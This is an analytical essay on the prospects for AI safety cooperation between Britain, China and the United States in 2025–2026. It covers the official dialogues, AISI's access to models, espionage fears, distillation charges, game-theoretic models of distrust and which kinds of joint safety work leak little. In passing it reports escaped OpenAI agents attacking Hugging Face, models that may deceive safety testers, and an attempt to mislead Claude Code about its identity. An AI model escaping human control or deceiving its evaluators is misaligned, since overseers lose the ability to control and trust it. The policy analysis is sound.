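There was some reason in 2024 to think that Britain and China could do more. *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, by Castro and Xu, drew on interviews with AI experts in both countries. The experts shared safety priorities and had a similar understanding of the benefits and risks of open-source AI. They agreed on the merits of closer collaboration, although Castro and Xu also found obstacles to it. People who give interviews about collaboration may well favour it more than their governments do, so the interviews are better evidence that British and Chinese specialists could work together than that officials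 would let them.

David Lammy, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing and Shanghai that October, three months after the Labour Party took office. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, urged him to use the trip to talk about AI safety. Singer took three proposals from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists:

- agreements on emergency preparedness, with a way for safety authorities in different countries to convene;
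- a framework for halting the development of models that show certain levels of risk;
- public funding for independent research on verification.

Singer thought these proposals were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or reveal Western ones. He was more cautious about technical exchanges, which could accidentally improve Chinese AI. He wanted Britain to examine each exchange first and thought it had enough expertise to do so.

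The first official AI dialogue took place seven months later, in Beijing. The Chinese delegation came from the Foreign Ministry, the economic planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The British side included officials from the Foreign Office, the technology and business departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy. Sun Xiaobo's arms control department led for China, whereas the North America department had led in Geneva. This suggests China treated the British meeting more as a discussion of AI and less as a way to steady the wider relationship.

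The published results were thin. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides discussed opportunities, challenges and their respective policies, and supported "practical cooperation" without naming any. The most specific points concerned the United Nations. Both governments would advance the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and help developing countries build AI capacity. China had been promoting the second aim at the UN through a resolution, an action plan and a group of supportive countries.

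The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention AI models escaping human control, biological weapons or testing. Britain may have raised these subjects, given its usual interests, but it had not published an account when AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, covered the meeting. Concordia AI still saw some promise in the dialogue, because talks between Washington and Beijing seemed to have stalled and Britain could help China and the West keep talking. That was a reasonable hope in 2025, but nothing published since shows Britain carrying messages between the two sides.

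Keir Starmer went to Beijing in January 2026, the first British prime minister to do so in eight years. He and Xi Jinping talked for 80 minutes, twice the scheduled time, and called for a "comprehensive strategic partnership". Michigan Public's *Starmer and Xi call for deeper U.K.-China ties* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes progress on whisky tariffs and visa-free travel but does not mention AI. Under one agreement expected that day, British police would work with Chinese authorities and manufacturers to keep boat engines away from people-smuggling gangs. That would be joint action on a security problem, but neither government would have to reveal anything the other could use against it.

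The second AI dialogue was held on 20 May 2026, again in Beijing. The first had also been on 20 May, but two details in MLex's report indicate that this was a separate meeting. The report places it on a Wednesday, which fits 2026 and not 2025, and gives Chris Jones, the British chair, a new job title. The same ministries and departments attended. They again exchanged views on policy, supported practical cooperation and agreed to keep talking about global governance. The 2026 account contains little, if anything, that the officials could not have agreed a year earlier.

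Two weeks later the foreign ministers held a broader strategic dialogue. Yvette Cooper, who had succeeded Lammy, said Britain was willing to deepen cooperation in fields including AI, trade, finance, energy and climate change. Wang Yi asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way". Both remarks come from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), which records no agreement specifically on AI.

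Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. In their first call, reported in early September, Xi named technology among the sectors where the two countries should cooperate more. Burnham spoke of pragmatic collaboration on growth but also raised domestic security, Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Xi and Burnham* (2026). Britain and China have stayed in contact under Burnham, but the change of prime minister has not led to a joint project on AI safety.

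### British testers, American models

AISI is the main reason any government would want to work with Britain on AI safety. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies, and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The American equivalent, CAISI, gets about $10 million. AISI was also among the few to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos. A Chinese institute would have few better places to learn how to test models for dangerous abilities.

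However, much of what AISI knows comes from models that American companies voluntarily let it study. Britain also shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada will share information on AI security partly through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". British officials could not pass such information to Beijing without damaging the alliance. They would also have to consider whether companies would keep letting AISI study unreleased models if its staff were working with Chinese scientists.

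Access to new models quickly became a problem in the summer and autumn of 2026. Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

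Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

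An unnamed British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government's public statement said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

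| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a published letter |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | AISI's director, in the same letter |
| The White House asked two companies to hold models back | Unnamed American sources, and a British official speaking to Bloomberg |
| AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on the record |
| AISI lost access to new models generally | No minister |

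It is unclear from Narayan's announcement whether the request to OpenAI and Anthropic still applies, because Google was not one of the companies in Politico's report. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute is good evidence that Britain depends on Washington, but weaker evidence that Washington prevents it from cooperating with China. The American official spoke about securing US systems, not about British contacts with Beijing, and the reports do not link the request to the dialogue in May. The dispute is more likely to make British officials cautious about working with China. If Britain can lose early access to a model over a domestic US security review, they have an obvious reason to avoid giving Washington another motive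 to withhold it.

Dependence on America would matter less if Britain and China worked together on non-American models. AISI had already tested one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, that August. Britain and China could in principle compare their results on such a model without exposing American secrets. They have announced no plan to do this, so American control over models cannot be the whole explanation.

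### Spying and "overstretched" security

Chinese officials give another explanation for the lack of progress. A few days before the 2025 dialogue, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, called international cooperation on AI urgent and said risk testing was needed. He then warned that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security" and obstructing scientific work between the countries. Wang's request about "security boundaries" a year later was a more polite version of this warning. Xi made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, although Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) read it as aimed at the United States.

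China itself defines national security broadly. Its white paper of May 2025 opposed overstretching the concept but placed AI within a "big security" framework of more than 20 domains, according to AI Safety in China. The complaint would be more persuasive if Beijing said which British restrictions served no security purpose. Zheng and Wang named none in the published versions of their remarks.

Britain's published evidence is not conclusive either. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Smout and Piper reported in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that the centre considered China probably the best equipped to carry one out. The warning is a forecast based on capability and intent, and the intelligence behind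 it is secret. When a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions later that month, Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not determined who they were.

Prosecutors charged the parliamentary researcher and another man in 2024 but dropped the case in 2025 before a trial, so the courts have not provided the missing proof. Both men denied spying. The dropped case does not prove that they were guilty or that the wider concern is false. Outsiders are left relying on the word of the security services, whose warnings British officials have to take seriously whether or not a jury ever hears the evidence.

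The argument over spying has spread to AI safety. After the Cyber Security Centre's assessment, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of using old allegations about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI development. She said this would not help mutual trust and would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

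Both governments have a point, but about different kinds of work. A risk of espionage is a strong reason to keep Chinese researchers away from AISI's unreleased models and its methods for breaking their safeguards, but a poor reason to refuse to agree on a telephone number for AI emergencies. Britain has not publicly explained which work it considers too risky to do with China, and China has not publicly proposed a project that would be safe enough.

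### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to try again with a larger group, the G20 major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told reporters before the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain's relationships with the European Union, the United States and China put it in a unique position, and that expertise such as AISI's could make it an "honest broker". His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups settled principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

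He gave the plan more detail on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. G20 leaders would agree it in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
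- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, in science and medicine for instance, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The same day, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI warned that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace.

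Incident reporting and independent checks could both lead to joint action, but as Downing Street has described them, they are duties for companies. No government would have to share an incident report with another or admit foreign experts to its laboratories. The United States and China could therefore sign up to all four guardrails and still be on the first of the five steps, where they were after the Bletchley summit.

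Even that would be difficult. Trump rejected any global control of AI in the week Burnham made his pitch, and he wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, his administration secured all the members' endorsement of the Carolina Principles, American guidelines that urge governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI. Leaders are due to adopt them at the Miami summit in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Britain would then start its G20 presidency just after the group had adopted a text favouring lighter rules. The compact could be compatible with that text, since existing bodies such as AISI could do the independent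 checking, but Burnham would have to persuade Washington to accept it on those terms.

China's likely objection is that it prefers the United Nations, as its spokesman restated in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). But that preference evidently does not stop it from signing non-binding texts elsewhere. China endorsed the Carolina Principles, which came from the G20 and from Washington, and in 2025 it signed the Paris summit's statement, which Britain refused to sign, citing national security and "global governance".

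*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead, but that the compact needs the support of both the United States and China. According to a Greek summary, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Politico came to much the same conclusion and reported that the form of the compact was still unclear and that private talks would come first. Earlier in the year, a Chatham House report on the deadlock in AI governance (2026) had given a general reason for doubt: both powers put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers are falling further behind in AI capacity.

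Britain could have joined a coalition without them. In September, 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, but Britain was "noticeably absent", as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) put it. Staying out may have preserved Britain's standing as a go-between, or may only have avoided annoying Trump.

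Burnham's claim to be an honest broker is weak. In the same UN speech, he announced a partnership on military AI with the US Department of War. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* describes it as a way to speed up delivery of systems that work together and strengthen deterrence. Such a partnership is normal between allies, but Beijing can hardly regard Britain, the junior partner, as neutral. Washington has also shown that it can interrupt AISI's supply of models. The United States and China need an intermediary less than they did in 2025, because they now have their own dialogue and plans for an incident channel.

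Britain could still help by drafting standards. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the published text does not exclude China. The institute is due to release proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Governments and companies will need common answers to questions such as what counts as an AI incident and what an incident report should contain. Washington and Beijing left the first question unanswered in September. AISI has the staff to propose an answer, which both governments could use without trusting Britain with secrets.

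## How does distrust turn a shared risk into a reason to hold back?

Two governments can fear the same AI accident and still refuse to work together to prevent it. Political scientists have explained this mostly by studying weapons, and two of their ideas also fit AI well. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A state that worries about relative gains may turn down a deal that would benefit it, because the deal would benefit a rival more.

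### The fear of being cheated

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who suspects that someone will leave has a reason to leave first. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because the others then expect him to go. States are in a similar position, since no world authority can make them keep their promises.

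In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Jervis compares with the Stag Hunt, each player gains by breaking the deal even if the other keeps it. If they play only once, both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it.

Whether the United States and China face a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the project. Warning each other about an escaped AI agent resembles the Stag Hunt, since the agent could attack systems in both countries. A mutual slowdown in AI development looks more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least to a government that agrees with Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Such a government would be tempted to speed up in secret while its rival kept the agreement.

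Jervis thought the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would suffer if it were exploited. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Its advocates warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

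In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used much the same reasoning as the advocates, writing that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Anyone who agrees with him will want a lot of reassurance before cooperating with China.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Frontier models do not meet the second condition. An American company might use Mythos only to secure its own networks, but officials in Beijing cannot tell that from outside.

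### The fear of falling behind

Cooperation can fail even if nobody cheats. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist reply to scholars who thought international institutions could help states work together. Grieco wrote that, in the realist view, the lack of a world government makes states less willing to cooperate "even when they share common interests". A partner that keeps every promise may still gain more from the deal and use its extra strength later. In Grieco's formula for this worry, a state multiplies its partner's advantage by a number for how much it minds such gaps, then subtracts the result from its own payoff. He expected the number to be higher between enemies than between friends.

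In an example with invented numbers, one country leads in AI and the other follows. A joint safety project would be worth 3 points to each in accidents avoided. But their scientists would also learn from each other how to build better models. The leader would leak know-how worth 4 points to the follower and receive know-how worth 1 point in return.

Suppose this know-how matters only for the countries' relative positions. The project then moves the follower 3 points closer to the leader (4 − 1). If each government gives its relative position a weight of *w*, the leader's payoff is 3 − 3*w* and the follower's is 3 + 3*w*. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The leader therefore refuses once *w* is greater than 1, even though the project would make both countries safer. If *w* is 1.5, the leader's payoff is −1.5.

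| Case | Leader leaks | Follower leaks | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leader refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal leaks | 4 | 1 | 3 − 3*w* | 3 + 3*w* | *w* is above 1 |
| Equal leaks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Almost no leaks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 − 0.1*w* | 3 + 0.1*w* | *w* is above 30 |
| Unequal leaks, but safety worth 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 − 3*w* | 9 + 3*w* | *w* is above 3 |

The leader accepts the project if leaks are equal, no matter how much it cares about its lead. If there are almost no leaks, only a government obsessed with its lead would refuse. A greater danger also makes the leader more willing to accept, because it raises the project's value.

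Distrust matters because nobody knows beforehand how much will leak. A leader that expects to leak 8 points instead of 4 will refuse the project once *w* passes about 0.43. The project then doesn't take place, so the leader never finds out whether its estimate was wrong.

In the first case, the leader refuses only if it cares more about a point of its lead than about a point of its own safety, which is a rather strong preference. This fits Snidal's finding in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains matters much less when the underlying game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less when there are more than two competitors. But the United States and China are close to the two-player case, because their companies build nearly all frontier models.

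The example also implies that the follower should be eager for joint research, and Chinese officials did ask at Bletchley Park for countries to share AI knowledge. Joint research could narrow the gap, so an American who cares about the lead has reason to refuse it. A joint limit on development could instead keep the gap where it is and prevent the follower from catching up, which gives a Chinese official reason to be suspicious of such limits.

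### American grounds for distrust

The loudest American complaint in 2026 was about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can transfer some of the strong model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly shared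 premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American bans on users in China. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

In July, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios had already accused one of the six, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*.

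China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. It also said that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", as Business Standard reported. The ministry's answers are in tension, since one denies the charge and the other says the practice is common. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate but object to the secrecy and scale of the distillation they allege.

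The advisory is detailed but does not settle the matter. "Awareness" is a much weaker charge than direction, and the agencies qualified even that with "likely". Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain some of the discrepancy. The general accusation is still plausible, but outsiders cannot check how much of any Chinese model came from American ones.

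American officials worry largely about losing their lead. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. This is almost exactly the worry in the worked example. The agencies also warned that copied abilities could strengthen China's armed forces and its cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

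This gives American officials an idea of what Chinese companies might do with any further access. It doesn't directly rule out joint safety work, since a company can distil a model by posing as an ordinary customer. The problem is worst where safety testers want the same information as those trying to copy a model. According to the agencies, the more advanced campaigns extracted the step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Safety testers would also like to read that reasoning to find out whether a model is deceiving them.

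The agencies' advice to American companies could make trust harder to build. They recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copies trained on them turn out worse. This is a reasonable defence, but a Chinese laboratory that tested an American model for dangerous abilities through an ordinary account could never be sure it had seen the model's real answers.

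Theft of model weights would be more serious than distillation, because the thief would have the model itself instead of an imitation and could train away its safeguards. The September advisory concerns copying through outputs, so it is not evidence that any of the six companies has stolen weights. Fear of theft still matters, because a single theft could wipe out a developer's whole advantage and nobody could undo it.

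A joint project also carries more risk for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Moonshot, because they keep the weights of their best models secret and the project could expose them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify, so it has no secret weights to expose.

Americans also assume that civilian AI in China will reach the military. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology in Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, explained why in an interview with Schneider, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view. He argued that Chinese cloud companies already serve those agencies, so they will obviously supply them with AI too.

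This inference about how the Chinese system works is sensible, but it does not prove that the army uses a particular model. Chhabra's employer also competes with Chinese developers. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that the United States and its allies should keep as large a lead over China as possible.

Chinese scholars can make the same complaint about Anthropic. Researchers at Fudan University point out that the company introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the following month. They also note that Claude was the first frontier model authorised for classified American networks. Anthropic has set limits on how the military may use Claude, but its ban on mass domestic surveillance covers Americans and would do little to reassure people in China.

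Amodei had gone further in a January 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He meant this as a defence of democracy, but a Chinese security official would have to treat it as a threat. An article excerpted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises the essay for never discussing the security dilemma.

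### Chinese grounds for distrust

Many people in Beijing believe that Americans talk about AI safety to stay ahead. Amodei gave them their strongest evidence on 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow down improvements in their models so that safety work could keep up. He was convinced of this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face.

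He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

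Amodei's plan includes China only at the third step, and he promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. He also wanted the United States to withhold advanced chips, stop distillation and keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kumari explains in *AI slow down* (2026) that, under his plan, democracies can slow down only as far as that lead allows. But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

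Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown that weekend. Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance and that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper *Global Times* was blunter, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

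Beijing is partly right, because Amodei openly says he wants China to stay behind. Anthropic had argued the same in *2028* (2026), a policy paper it published on 14 May, the day of Trump's welcome ceremony in Beijing.

The evidence that safety is a pretext is much weaker. Amodei's first step would put outside evaluators inside his own company regardless of what China did. He also does not speak for Washington. Trump called the campaign for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His administration openly pursues a lead and has usually treated talk of AI safety as an obstacle to it. But a Chinese official has little reason to care whether Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown on his terms would leave China behind either way.

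The suspicion predates the essay. When the Biden administration tightened its rules on exporting chips and model weights in January 2025, Guo accused the United States of trying to preserve its hegemony by ranking countries in AI, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Before the talks of September 2026, the columnist Chen Xia predicted that Washington would use them to promote rules that kept other nations at a permanent disadvantage, as Asia Times reported. He thought China wanted only a fairer say. But Chinese writers also think about relative position. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is a scholar, not an official, but an American reader could reasonably find this as worrying as Chinese readers found Amodei.

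Some Americans think a longer lead over China would make cooperation easier. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. They also recommend developing ways to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. Jervis's theory supports part of their argument, since a state that can withstand being cheated finds it easier to trust. But he also warned that a state made safe by being stronger than others can use that safety to exploit them, so they arm themselves in response. Bauschard, in *The Race to What* (2026), asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. On Jervis's reasoning, China would build faster and cooperate less.

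The value of a lead is disputed. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the competition, and notes that Amodei earlier forecast transformative AI for 2026 or 2027. If the next two years are not decisive, a few months of leaked know-how matter less and *w* should be lower.

Some people who promote the idea of an AI race with China also profit from it. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites the advertisement to argue that the idea of a race benefits the companies that promote it. The idea may still be true, but the companies' interest in it is a reason not to assume that official distrust reflects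 only China's behaviour.

Better communication would remove only some of this distrust. Jervis later argued in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists and neoliberals disagree less about how much conflict exists than about how much of it is unnecessary. Explanations might calm a Chinese fear that Mythos is preparation for an attack, but they would not change the correct belief that Americans want to stay ahead.

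### Is distrust decisive?

Distrust alone does not prevent cooperation, as events in September 2026 showed. The three agencies made their accusation on the 8th, Amodei published his essay on the 12th and Beijing denounced it on the 14th. Yet Bessent proposed incident notification on the 20th, and by the end of that week Trump and Xi had agreed to create the notification channel.

Bessent distrusts China as much as most American officials do. In June he told the Economic Club of New York, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Bessent put this risk above safety and job losses. But he had promised a joint protocol on AI a month before the speech, and he opened the dialogue three months after it. His positions are compatible if he thinks that incident warnings give away very little.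 In the worked example, a government can care far more about its lead than about the danger and still accept a project that leaks very little.

He also said in June that the Chinese were willing to talk only "because we are ahead". But the United States had a more comfortable lead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved nothing, than in 2026. One failed meeting is weak evidence, but it gives American officials some reason to doubt that a bigger lead would bring more cooperation.

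Distrust seems to determine what the American and Chinese governments will do together more than whether they will do anything. American complaints about Chinese AI companies were louder in 2026 than in 2025, yet the governments talked in 2026 and not in 2025. They have agreed to warn each other of incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange testing practices, but neither has proposed that its scientists examine the other's unreleased models. Washington has accused Chinese companies of distillation, but as of mid-September it had imposed no sanctions over the practice, according to NDTV, which described how hard it was for the administration to restrain China without provoking new limits on rare earths.

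Chinese experts disagree about how much trust must come before dialogue. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said, in the syndicated report that NDTV republished, that China has always required "mutual political trust" before discussing sensitive technical issues, and that it would like the United States to remove its "containment measures". When the two governments agreed on "strategic stability" in May 2026, Liu explains, Beijing took the phrase to include respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan. If political trust also requires agreement on Taiwan, cooperation on AI safety will be delayed for a long time.

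Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks crisis mechanisms can come sooner. He told The Straits Times, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that incident notification requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Agreed contacts, a shared way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each government find out what had happened and whether it was deliberate.

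Sun has the better argument for this kind of work, because being cheated would do little harm. A false warning would waste some of the recipient's time, whereas a leaked training method cannot be taken back. Beijing also agreed to the channel even though Washington had not removed its export controls, which shows that Jiang's condition is not absolute.

But shared vulnerability does not guarantee that governments will communicate in a crisis. The Straits Times recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told the newspaper that the notification mechanism was easily achievable, but he doubted that the two governments would use it effectively and expected it to do little to slow their competition.

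The worry that China would gain more from cooperation explains less of Britain's reluctance than of America's, because most of the valuable know-how that AISI could leak belongs to American companies. Britain worries more about espionage and about losing Washington's confidence.

Washington also reportedly limits what it shares with Britain, as in the dispute over AISI's access to new models, even though Britain is a close ally and in no position to overtake it. Some American reluctance to share would therefore remain even if Washington trusted Beijing as much as it trusts London.

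## Which safety work can rivals share without giving away an advantage?

Some kinds of joint safety work would reveal more to a rival than others. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical AI safety and judged that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification research and shared protocols. They expected shared infrastructure and joint model evaluations to be harder.

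### How safety work can help a rival

One of the four risks the researchers considered is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. RLHF can teach a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also makes the model better at following instructions in general, including instructions from hackers. A government that wanted to keep this improvement to itself, or wanted nobody to have it, would regret sharing the method.

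Some safety research has less of this side effect. "Unlearning" methods, for example, take abilities away by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that many of these methods only suppress the knowledge, which comes back after a little retraining. Developers need to know this, but it can also help an attacker recover the knowledge.

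Another risk, the relative-gains problem, is that a country that is behind might gain more than its rival, either from a project's results or from the computers and expertise that come with it.

Joint work can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For instance, to estimate how much damage AI cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need details about that infrastructure, including its weak points, that few governments would share with a rival.

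Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way to gain access) in software that both countries later use, or run its own dangerous experiments on shared computers.

### Why protocols and verification research look easier

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area against each risk.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
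|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a safety framework that sets out what a developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Drafting one mostly means writing down what both sides already know, and it doesn't require working with a model. The danger is political, because a country can misuse an agreed standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards. The researchers say this gives China cover to make foreign companies follow telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had largely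 pushed through, though they consider such misuse the exception.

Verification research looks for ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The verifier needs to learn only enough to confirm or refute the claim, for example that a model was trained on a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator tries to discover something new about the model. Sharing this research still carries some risk, because designing checks that run on chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. The researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The favourable rating applies mainly to work on the methods, since inspectors inside a working data centre could see much more, including its security systems.

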